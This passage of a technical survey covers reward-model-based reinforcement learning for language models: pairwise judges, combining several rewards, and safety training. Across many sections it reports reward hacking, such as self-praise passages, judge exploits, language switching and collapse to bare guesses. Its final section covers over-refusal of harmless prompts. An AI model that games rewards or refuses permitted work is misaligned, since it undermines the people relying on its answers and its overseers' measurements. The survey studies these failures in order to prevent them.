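The model with the highest WritingBench score had come to produce mostly gibberish, so WritingBench is a poor guide to quality here. The in-house score is more credible.

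People also compared answers to 166 prompts. They rated Writing-R1 better than the fine-tuned model on 47, worse on 13 and equal on 106, a clear improvement. Against the model trained with the scalar reward, Writing-R1 was better on 28, worse on 18 and equal on 120. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 percent of the time, so the human ratings don't establish that the pairwise judge was better than the scalar reward.

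The evidence on reward hacking is stronger. In creative writing, policies often learn to add a passage explaining how well the text meets the request. These passages made up 22 percent of the average answer after scalar training from the base model, 10 percent for the fine-tuned model and 4 percent for Writing-Zero. Writing-Zero's answers were also 31 percent shorter than those from scalar training.

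The pairwise judge achieved this despite being less accurate than the scalar model. On two sets of writing preferences, it chose the preferred answer 57.5 and 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.7 and 62.8 percent for the scalar model. Taking eight votes raised the judge's accuracy to 59.2 and 57.6 percent.

Jia and colleagues changed the judge and the algorithm together, so either change could explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues found that, in one setting, replacing scalar scores with within-group wins was enough to prevent excessively long answers. Running BRPO on the scalar model's scores, with +1 for any answer that outscores the reference, would show whether the written critiques added anything.

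### Reasoning before a chat answer

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, kept the scalar reward model but trained the policy to reason at length before answering, as models trained on mathematics do. The reward model scores only the final answer. When it also scored the reasoning, the average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4.

They trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 7 billion on about 7,500 real user prompts. The models generated eight answers per prompt, which a Skywork reward model scored. Most runs began with fine-tuning on 6,000 examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model that reasons has a counterpart trained the same way without reasoning. The table shows the reasoning models' average score on three chat benchmarks (WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2) and their score on a creative writing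 benchmark. Language models grade all four benchmarks.

| Starting model | Chat, fine-tuned only | Chat, DPO | Chat, PPO | Chat, GRPO | Writing, PPO | Writing, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 11.5 | 21.7 | 25.2 | 35.4 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama Instruct | 19.4 | 30.1 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 85.3 | 84.3 |
| Qwen base | 18.8 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 34.7 | 77.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen Instruct | 21.1 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 39.2 | 76.5 | 75.6 |

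GRPO gave the best chat scores in every comparison, but PPO gave the better writing scores. On the Qwen base model, GRPO lowered the writing score from the 69.5 it had before reinforcement learning. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't tune the settings extensively, and their DPO runs used only answers from the starting model, so the results may understate what PPO and DPO can do.

After GRPO, the reasoning models led their non-reasoning counterparts on chat by 3.3 to 8.2 points. For the two base models, most of this advantage came from fine-tuning. The Llama gap narrowed from 4.4 points before reinforcement learning to 3.3 after it, and the Qwen gap narrowed from 6.8 to 3.7. Only the Instruct models gained more from reinforcement learning with reasoning than without it.

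On tests with checkable answers, all four reasoning models improved slightly in competition mathematics but got worse on the instruction-following test IFEval, where the Llama base model fell from 56.0 to 36.4 percent. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the decline on IFEval to the reward model, which can't reliably detect whether an answer obeys a rule such as "do not use commas."

The choice of reward model mattered more than reasoning. With ArmoRM, the reasoning Llama base model reached only 14.8 on chat. A newer Skywork reward model raised the score to 39.0, but accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 61.1 percent before reinforcement learning to 47.7 percent.

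In a small blind human evaluation on 50 WildBench prompts, the reasoning model beat its counterpart without reasoning on 62 percent of prompts, a margin that two equal models would reach about 12 percent of the time. WildBench's automatic judge scored the model without reasoning at 33.2, far above the 16.3 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but the Llama model ranked higher in the human evaluation on 60 percent of prompts. The sample is too small to establish which of these two is better, but the automatic judge may have overstated the gain from reward-model training.

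Reasoning didn't prevent reward hacking. Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely." After 70 steps, 96 percent of the reasoning model's answers contained it, compared with 19 percent for the model without reasoning, which caught up by step 100. With the normal reward, both models' answers grew by almost 170 words. The model without reasoning added more bullet points, while the reasoning model more often praised its own answer or ended with an offer to continue the conversation.

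### Putting a verifier first

Some tasks have a checkable answer, but the quality of the explanation also matters. Pronesti and colleagues' G3PO ranks answers first by a verifier's result and then, among answers with the same result, by a process reward model's score. It converts the ranks to advantages with GOPO's formula. Suppose two correct answers have process scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.95 and 0.3. GOPO, applied to the process scores alone, would give the top advantage, +2, to the wrong answer that scored 0.95. G3PO gives that answer −0.67, below both correct answers.

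The mathematics results are averages over seven benchmarks, from one training run each.

| Training signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier alone, GRPO | 37.4% |
| Equal sum of verifier and process score, GRPO | 37.5% |
| 80% verifier and 20% process score, GRPO | 39.5% |
| G3PO | 42.1% |

Pronesti and colleagues credit the verifier's strict priority. But if process scores lie between 0 and 1, as they assume, an 80 percent weight on the verifier also ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, in the same order as G3PO. The remaining 2.6 points must come from something else, such as chance or the even spacing, which gives the process score more influence among correct answers.

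The process reward model can still mislead the policy. When training lasted three times as long, accuracy on a set of competition problems fell by 0.5 points under G3PO and by 1.6 under GRPO with the summed reward, and answers became 1.9 and 2.4 times as long, respectively. If all the answers in a group are correct, G3PO ranks them by process score alone and still assigns advantages up to 2. Such groups become more common as the policy improves, so the process reward model's influence grows. The verifier's mistakes also directly affect the ranking.

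G3PO needs a verifier during training, so it can't be trained on most chat prompts, but its benefits may carry over to open-ended answers. Pronesti and colleagues tested models trained on multiple-choice medical questions by having Claude Opus 5 grade their free-form answers to 2,242 prompts against expert rubrics. G3PO scored 48.1 percent, GRPO with a verifier 45.4 percent, and GOPO 19.1 percent. The GOPO model had produced unusable output on the multiple-choice tests, so its low score may partly reflect broken formatting.

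Reflection AI combines the two signals differently for instructions that a program can check. An answer gets a reward only if it passes the program's check and a judge finds that it addresses the request. When the reward depended on the program alone, the policy learned to satisfy the constraint while avoiding the task.

### Chat-training recipes from developers

Developers' reports show a move toward generative judges. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model judged answers to open-ended questions itself. Taking six votes raised its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 87.0 to 89.6 percent. *DeepSeek-R1* then used a separate reward model for helpfulness.

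NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the fullest account of a pairwise judge in GRPO. NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict human ratings, penalizing larger errors more. The judge scores each of two answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). In each group of 16 answers, it compares every answer with the next, and the last with the first. Each answer therefore appears once in each position, which reduces position bias. An answer's reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores.

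If the two helpfulness scores are equal, NVIDIA subtracts the ranking from 3.5, adds the result to the first score and subtracts it from the second. Two answers that both score 4 become 4.5 and 3.5 with a ranking of 3, and 6.5 and 1.5 with a ranking of 1. Since the ranking scale has no middle value, two equally good answers always end up at least one point apart.

Responses grew rapidly during this training, mostly in the reasoning, which the judge never saw. NVIDIA responded with an adjustment based on length relative to the group:

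adjustment = 0.5 · (w − mean of w), with w = 1 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

It applies this formula separately to the reasoning and the answer. The shortest and longest are always 0.5 points apart, whether they differ by 10 tokens or 1,000, so the formula magnifies small differences in length just as GRPO's division magnifies small differences in score. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer also earn a bonus of 0.5 each if the response's judged quality is in roughly the top fifth of the group. Verbosity fell by 30 percent without a loss of accuracy.

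The finished model scored 67.7 on Arena-Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, compared with 57.8 for a Qwen model of similar size. The score reflects all of NVIDIA's training, so it doesn't isolate the gain from preferences. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps the same length controls but compares every pair of answers to get a better signal.

Length can be controlled with little loss in measured quality. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales rewards within the group raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8, and its answers averaged 1,178 tokens. That score also comes from an automatic judge.

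Reflection AI uses a judge to compare each of Beam's answers with a fixed answer from another model. The judge considers nine criteria, including correctness, focus and tone, and chooses one of five levels of preference. These levels are converted to scores from 0 to 1. Beam's answer is in the same position in every comparison within a group, so subtracting the group's mean score in GRPO removes any constant bonus for that position. When the comparison answers were too weak, the task became too easy and the scores no longer distinguished Beam's answers from one another.

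Scoring answers individually worked less well because the scores in each group covered only about a quarter of the available range. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which would undo a uniform compression, so the individual scores were probably also noisier relative to the differences in quality.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a first version of the recipe in which quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge. In a second version, with stronger judges and comparison answers, quality leveled off early. In the final version, it kept improving after the developers fixed specific exploits. For example, Beam had learned from customer-service tasks to ask unnecessary follow-up questions, so the developers added penalties for unneeded content and for withholding an answer, weighting each penalty by how often its detector agreed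 with human labels. They also penalized answer length.

They forecast which habits a reward would spread, too. If a share p of answers shows a habit, and those answers score g group standard deviations above the others, the log-odds of the habit grow at a rate proportional to

g · p(1 − p)

A few dozen scored groups are enough to estimate g and p before training. For the same g, a habit found in half of the answers grows about five times as fast as one found in 5% of them. Reflection AI used such forecasts to suppress rigid templates and unnecessary formatting.

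Every two weeks, people rated new answers to 200 to 300 prompts, and the developers used these ratings to recalibrate the judges. Raters cared most about thorough coverage in early versions of the model but more about focus as it improved, so a judge calibrated only at the start would have kept rewarding coverage.

In the final evaluation, an automatic judge predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2 in 56.5 percent of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3 percent. This is good evidence that the recalibrated judge tracked human preferences. The win rates don't measure the gain from GRPO, because Beam also had other training and was compared with another company's model.

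## Combining several reward models in one advantage

Developers usually want several things from an answer at once, and they often have a separate score for each. NVIDIA adjusted its judge's scores for length, for example, and *DeepSeek-R1* added rewards for format and language. GRPO needs a single advantage for each answer, so the usual recipe adds the K rewards, with weights w₁ to w_K, and normalizes the total R within the group to get the advantage A:

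R = w₁R₁ + … + w_K R_K

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) cites a safety experiment that gave a weight of 1 to each of four scores, for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. A reward's influence depends on both its weight and how widely its scores spread within the group, so rewards with equal weights can have unequal influence.

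### The widest score controls the sum

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Take a helpfulness score H and a safety score S with standard deviations σ_H and σ_S, and let σ be the standard deviation of their sum. Normalizing the sum doesn't change a correlation, so

corr(S, A) = cov(S, H + S) / (σ_S · σ) = ( σ_S² + cov(H, S) ) / (σ_S · σ)

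If the two scores are independent, their covariance is zero and the safety score's correlation with the advantage is σ_S/σ, where σ² = σ_H² + σ_S². If the standard deviations are 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, σ is 2.06. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.97 with helpfulness and 0.24 with safety.

The next table shows four answers with these standard deviations. The scores are differences from the group mean, and the last column is their sum after each is normalized separately.

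| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Add, then normalize | Normalize, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and safe | +2 | +0.5 | +1.21 | +2 |
| Helpful but unsafe | +2 | −0.5 | +0.73 | 0 |
| Unhelpful but safe | −2 | +0.5 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Unhelpful and unsafe | −2 | −0.5 | −1.21 | −2 |

With the usual recipe, the policy learns to give the helpful but unsafe answer more often and the safe but unhelpful one less often.

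A negative correlation between the scores makes this worse. If their correlation is ρ, their covariance is ρσ_Hσ_S, and corr(S, A) has the same sign as σ_S + ρσ_H. In this example, corr(S, A) is negative when ρ is below −0.25. A small update then lowers the safety score on average, even though safety has a positive weight in the sum.

Removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, doesn't help because the correlations stay the same. A weight of 4 on safety would give the two scores equal influence, but only on prompts with these standard deviations. Girgis and colleagues show that adding the rewards before normalizing is equivalent to normalizing each reward separately and weighting it by w_kσ_k/σ, which changes from prompt to prompt.

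### Meeting two aims earns no more than meeting one

In *GDPO* (January 2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA and elsewhere pointed out a second fault. Their example uses groups of two answers, each scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group, the first answer fails both and the second passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another, the first answer again fails both but the second passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2.

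| Totals | GRPO on the sum | Dr. GRPO on the sum | Normalize, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |

GRPO gives both groups the same advantages. (Liu and colleagues divide by G − 1 in the standard deviation, so their figures are ±0.71 instead of ±1 and ±1.41 instead of ±2.) The problem is how much weight one group gets relative to another. If a single group contained all three kinds of answer, the one that met both aims would still get the largest advantage.

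Reward models rarely produce such round totals, but the same thing happens with continuous scores. GRPO's squared advantages average 1 in every group. If two scores are each normalized before being added, the squared sums average 2 + 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the scores within the group. This average is 4 when the scores are perfectly correlated, 2 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when ρ is −0.5. Normalizing first therefore gives more weight to prompts on which the reward models agree about which answers are better.

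Another of Liu and colleagues' examples doesn't work. Three answers get 1, 1 and 0 from one reward and 0, 0 and 1 from the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO on the sum gives each answer an advantage of zero. They state that normalizing each reward separately would produce nonzero advantages, but the second reward is 1 minus the first, so the two normalized scores cancel and the advantages are still zero.

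### GDPO and MO-GRPO

Group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO) normalizes each reward within the group and adds the results, optionally with weights. It then divides each sum by the standard deviation of the sums over the whole batch. This division keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Without it, some training runs failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model writes structured requests to outside software. One reward was 0 or 1, depending on the format of the output. The other ranged from −3 to 3, based on how well the tool names and parameters matched a reference. Both rewards were rule-based, so the experiment involved no reward model. The table shows averages over five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with four answers per prompt.

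| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO was 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

The variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the cause may instead be the difference in the rewards' scales. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. When all four answers in a group are equally wrong, only the format reward separates them, and GRPO's division turns that small difference into full-size advantages. Without the division, the difference stays small and has little effect on training compared with groups that differ in correctness. Leaving out the division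 can therefore give a useful reward too little influence if its range is narrow.

MO-GRPO, which appeared four months before GDPO, also normalizes each reward separately and adds the results, but it doesn't then normalize the sum across the batch. With K uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. The mean squared advantage is K, so each added reward weakens the KL penalty relative to the advantage term.

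Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and a readability score that usually varied more within a group. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained model's translations with those of the starting model.

| Method | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
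| Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO stopped translating, because English text contains no difficult Japanese words. In a similar test with Chinese, 69 percent of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6 percent of MO-GRPO's. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for writing in the wrong language, GRPO's share of wrong-language outputs fell to about 1 percent. Closing this loophole in the reward also removed most of MO-GRPO's lead, as GRPO's win rate rose from 33 to 71.5 percent, close to MO-GRPO's 74 percent.

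Ichihara and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences in only one of their tests, where they combined its score with a reward for staying close to a reference length. For the Llama model, GRPO raised the preference score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. They consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards. It avoids sacrificing one reward for the other, but it means the training achieved almost nothing, and no outside judge compared the answers.

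*GDPO*'s gains look smaller in tests by other researchers. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained four Qwen models on code with seven rewards computed by programs. GDPO's average over four benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for three of the models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. The paper's own method beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. It keeps the ordinary sum of rewards but divides by a number based on the correlations between them. This changes how much each group of answers counts, but the reward with the widest spread still determines which answers the policy reinforces. The spread of the rewards may therefore not have been GRPO's main problem in this experiment.

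*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to combine a Bradley-Terry preference score with a pass-or-fail checklist for image generation. Training on either reward alone lowered the score on the other, while training on the combination raised both.

### The cost of equal influence

Suppose someone asks for a pancake recipe. All the sampled answers are safe, but a safety model still scores them slightly differently because of their wording, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2. If the trainer adds the scores before normalizing, the safety score's correlation with the advantage is only 0.025. If the trainer normalizes them separately, the correlation is 0.71, the same as for helpfulness, and noise accounts for half of the advantage's variance. *RAGEN-2* bounds a similar amplification of noise for a single reward, but here a useless score also dilutes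 a useful one.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which trains with GDPO, relies on the small constant in the denominator to handle a nearly constant reward. That works for a format check that every answer passes, but not for a reward model, whose scores almost never tie.

A fixed scale for each reward would avoid the problem. Ichihara and colleagues tested this by estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and using those values throughout training. This worked nearly as well as MO-GRPO, with no reward hacking, and they conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group. They also warn that fixed values can make learning unstable when the type of text changes. On the pancake prompt, a safety scale estimated from many prompts, including dangerous ones, would keep the noise small.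 For Bradley-Terry models, the trainer would still need to subtract the group mean to remove each prompt's offset.

Equal influence also ignores how reliable each reward model is. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weights that reflect confidence or priority, but leave the choice of weights to later work.

### When the sum itself favors a shortcut

Better scaling can't help if the wrong behavior has the higher total reward. Suppose a policy can answer a mathematics problem in two ways. A quick guess is correct 10 percent of the time and always short. A worked solution is correct 91 percent of the time and short 10 percent. With one point for correctness and one for brevity, the guess earns 1.10 points on average and the solution 1.01.

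*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy trained with GRPO ends up always guessing in such a case, even if it starts with 45 percent solutions and 5 percent guesses. The proof covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for meeting just one of them, provided that the policy can obtain the easier reward more reliably. The result also holds for Dr. GRPO. The proof follows the average update and leaves out the KL penalty, which could stop the drift partway. The problem can occur even if neither reward contains an error. If the developer's true goal is 90 percent correctness and 10 percent brevity, a solution is worth 0.83 and a guess only 0.19, but the equally weighted sum still favors the guess.

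To test this, *Multi-Reward Hacking* trained two Qwen3 models on difficult mathematics problems. The primary reward was for a correct final answer. The second reward was for either responses under 200 tokens or negative final answers. Rewarding negative answers imitates a flawed grader, because only about 5 percent of the problems have a negative solution. The table shows the share of new problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts.

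| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 14.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Correctness alone | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum, GRPO | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| 90% correctness, GRPO | 20.2% | 4.0% | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| Constraint, GRPO | 14.0% | 3.5% | 22.2% | 4.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 2.1% |
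| Trust-anchored gating | 45.3% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 63.2% |

When the equal sum included the brevity reward, responses shrank to an average of nine tokens, just enough for a bare guess. When it included the other reward instead, nearly all the final answers became negative.

Giving correctness 90 percent of the weight prevented the collapse in only one of the four settings. For the smaller model and the negative-answer reward, every weight tested between 10 and 50 percent eventually led to collapse. If no answer in a group is correct, the answers differ only in the second reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight, so a weight of 0.1 produces the same advantages as 0.5. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same cancellation for a small added reward in training language-model agents. GDPO applies the weights after normalizing, which would preserve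 them in these groups, but the MO-GRPO row in the table uses equal weights.

The proposed defense, trust-anchored gating (TAG), has two stages. The trainer first runs 300 steps of GRPO on each reward alone and measures how far the policy moves from its starting point in KL divergence per token. The reward that moves it least becomes the anchor. The reasoning is that learning a shortcut, such as a nine-token guess, moves the policy far from the model's original answers. In the mathematics tests, the second reward moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so correctness became the anchor every time.

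Training then restarts from the original model with the reward

R = anchor · (1 + λ · second reward) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whether or not it is short, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short one earns 1. Compared with training on correctness alone, TAG shortened responses by 33 percent for the smaller model and 44 percent for the larger one, and the share of problems solved fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. TAG also worked on programming problems with speed as the second reward. The larger model solved 59.5 percent of them with TAG, 35.0 percent with the equal sum and 59.3 percent with correctness alone.

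The anchor in these experiments was always a verifier, and neither step carries over easily to reward models. A score that barely separates good answers from bad might also barely move the policy, and it would then be chosen as the anchor. *Multi-Reward Hacking* cautions that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true goal. The multiplication also requires a score with a meaningful zero. If a Bradley-Terry model gives an answer −1, meeting the second aim lowers its reward from −0.5 to −1, so the policy learns to avoid that aim. The developer would have to convert the anchor's score to a pass or a fail before multiplying.

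### Weights, constraints and priorities

A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between aims, a constraint sets a limit, and a priority order puts one aim first. They can lead to different policies. Suppose training could produce any of these three:

| Policy | Average helpfulness | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 10% |
| Y | 0.8 | 1% |
| Z | 0.4 | 0% |

If the objective is helpfulness minus w times the unsafe share, X is best when w is below 1.1, Z is best when w is above 40, and Y is best in between. The developer has to find that range by trial, and it shifts if a new reward model uses a different scale. A limit of 1 percent unsafe answers selects Y directly. A strict priority for safety selects Z, however much less helpful Z is. A gate like TAG's is less strict because it works on one answer at a time. With λ = 1, and helpfulness unrelated to safety within each policy, it selects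 Y.

Constrained training usually relies on a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that adjusts itself:

average reward − λ · (share of violations − limit)

The multiplier λ rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they drop below it. Girgis and colleagues applied this method to GRPO. They normalize the reward and the violations separately before applying the multipliers, because with a shared denominator, changing one multiplier would also change the effective weight of every other term.

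On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, they rewarded short answers and set minimum rates for correctness, valid format and whole-number answers.

| Method | Correct, 1.5B | Correct, 3B | Correct, 7B | Average length, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 127 |
| Constraints, add then normalize | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 120 |
| Constraints, normalize then add | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 257 |

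The last method's 7-billion-parameter model gave answers twice as long as GDPO's, trading some brevity for correctness as the method's constraints required. GDPO might have reached a similar balance with more weight on correctness. *Multi-Reward Hacking* combined the rewards before normalizing them, which may also help explain why the constraint failed in all four of its settings.

The best comparison with learned models of helpfulness and harm used PPO. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods for training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Safe RLHF maximizes helpfulness under a constraint on harm. Fast RL adjusts the weights of the two rewards during training. GAPO, the paper's own method, rescales the two objectives' gradients to the same length and computes an update direction intended to improve both. The reward models used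 for training also produced the scores in the table.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

The constraint barely changed harmlessness. The paper suggests that the starting model nearly satisfied it already, so the weight on safety fell quickly. The average harmlessness score did start above zero, on the safe side, although 31 percent of the answers were harmful. A limit on an average can allow many harmful answers if the others score high enough. Girgis and colleagues instead limit the share of violations. With a limit of 1 percent, the weight on safety would have kept rising for the same starting model.

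Liu and colleagues tested prioritizing correctness over length by giving the length reward only to correct answers. Before this, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 had hardly affected how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the 4,000-token limit. With the condition, GDPO's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, and the share of answers over the limit from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

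Overly strict priorities can also hinder learning. In a driving task, Girgis and colleagues used a reward that fell to zero after any collision or other serious violation. The model's score dropped from 0.65 before reinforcement learning to 0.61 after it, while their constrained method reached 0.77. With such a reward, if most answers in a group violate some rule, most rewards are zero and the policy can't learn which violations are worse.

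*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a priority order to learned scores in PPO training of a model that handles images and text. It makes safety the primary objective and helpfulness the secondary one, and normalizes their advantages separately before combining them.

*RVPO* (2026) notes that constraints require explicit thresholds and separate cost models, which limits their use with preference data. A safety model trained on answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe," like the one in *DeepSeek-R1*, has a natural cutoff, so it can supply a constraint or a gate. A helpfulness model trained only on preference pairs has no such cutoff, so it works better as the score that training maximizes within the safety model's limits.

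## Training for harmlessness without needless refusals

A model trained for safety has to refuse some requests and answer the rest. Developers therefore train it on both harmful prompts, such as a request for a bomb recipe, and harmless ones, including some that sound dangerous. The model often refuses a harmful prompt in every answer in a group, or complies in every one, so comparing the answers provides little information about safety. A safety score alone also rewards refusing harmless prompts, because a refusal is safe.

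### Groups that are all safe or all unsafe

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, analyze GRPO on harmful prompts, with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. As with rewards from a verifier, a group produces no update when all its answers get the same reward. If the policy answers a prompt safely 10 percent of the time, 57 percent of groups of eight contain both kinds of answer, but at 1 percent, only 8 percent do. No update is needed when every answer is safe, but the policy badly needs one when every answer is unsafe. When Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models with plain GRPO, half of the groups of eight contained only unsafe answers.

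They also found that the unsafe answers became more varied during training. When every advantage is zero, only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus (a reward for variety, which they add to the objective) still act on the policy. If the policy can only reach unsafe answers, these two terms lead it to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α, with α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

where λ_KL and λ_H are the weights of the penalty and the bonus. Chen and colleagues set both to 1, so α is one half. Two unsafe answers with reference probabilities of 90 and 10 percent would then move to 75 and 25 percent. *DeepSeekMath*'s objective has no entropy bonus. Without one, α is 1 and the policy only drifts back to the reference model.

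Continuous scores rarely tie, but they don't solve the problem. Suppose a safety model scores two groups of four.

| Group | Safety scores | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Four unsafe answers | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 | −1.26, −0.63, +0.63, +1.26 |
| Four refusals | 0.94, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | −1.26, −0.63, +0.63, +1.26 |

In the first group, GRPO reinforces two unsafe answers at full strength. In the second, it reinforces whatever wording the safety model scores higher. The absolute level of a safety score is meaningful, unlike that of a score from a model trained on pairs. Subtracting the group mean removes that level, and with it the information that every answer in the first group is unsafe.

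Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, use a moderation classifier to rate each answer to a harmful prompt from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm. If the highest rating is below 0.1, the reward is 1, and otherwise it is 1 minus that rating. They chose the threshold to leave the policy more freedom to explore, but it also gives all clearly safe answers the same safety reward, regardless of style.

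Trainers can also select prompts on which the model's answers differ. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a family of safety classifiers, describes sampling eight answers to each harmful prompt and dropping the prompt if all were safe or all unsafe. This removes groups that would give no training signal at the start of training, but it also removes the prompts on which the model always complies. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, discard only prompts that the model already handles well, then favor those of moderate difficulty. A language model grades each answer on four points, including whether a refusal offers constructive advice, so when every answer is a refusal, at least some of the differences in grades reflect things that matter to the user.

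### Why a safety score favors refusing

The Qwen3Guard Technical Report measures the incentive to refuse by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO, under two different rewards. The first was 1 if the Qwen3Guard safety classifier judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The second was the score from a learned helpfulness model, capped at −10 for unsafe responses and at −5 for refusals. The table gives results for the model when it reasons before answering. A larger Qwen model and WildGuard, another safety classifier, judged safety, and WildGuard also identified refusals.

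| Reward | Safe, WildGuard | Safe, Qwen judge | Refusals | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7 |
| Safety alone | 100% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7 |
| Safety, helpfulness and refusal penalty | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6 |

The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones, so most of the refusals in the second row were probably appropriate. But if the refusal rate covers the whole set, the model must have refused at least about half of the harmless prompts. The combined reward penalizes refusals even on harmful prompts, and the policy learned to respond without refusing outright. By the stricter judge's count, about one response in six was still unsafe. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9 to 51.2 percent with the combined reward.

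Kim and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on harmful prompts alone. The reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became short, and the model began refusing harmless requests. A stock apology, an irrelevant remark and a blank answer all receive the full safety reward, so training does not reward the policy for reasoning about the request.

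To address this, they mixed in harmless prompts, including some that merely sound harmful, and scored the answers to those prompts with a general preference reward model. This balanced safety and refusals better than using the preference model on all prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly assigned each general prompt to either its safety model or its helpfulness model.

### A reward model with four aspects

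Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, instead combined safety and usefulness in one reward. This is the experiment with four equal weights that Girgis and colleagues cite. They trained RoBERTa, a small text-reading network, to predict ratings of an answer's politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, each from 0 to 1. The ratings came from human annotations, and the network explained 85 percent of their variation on held-out examples.

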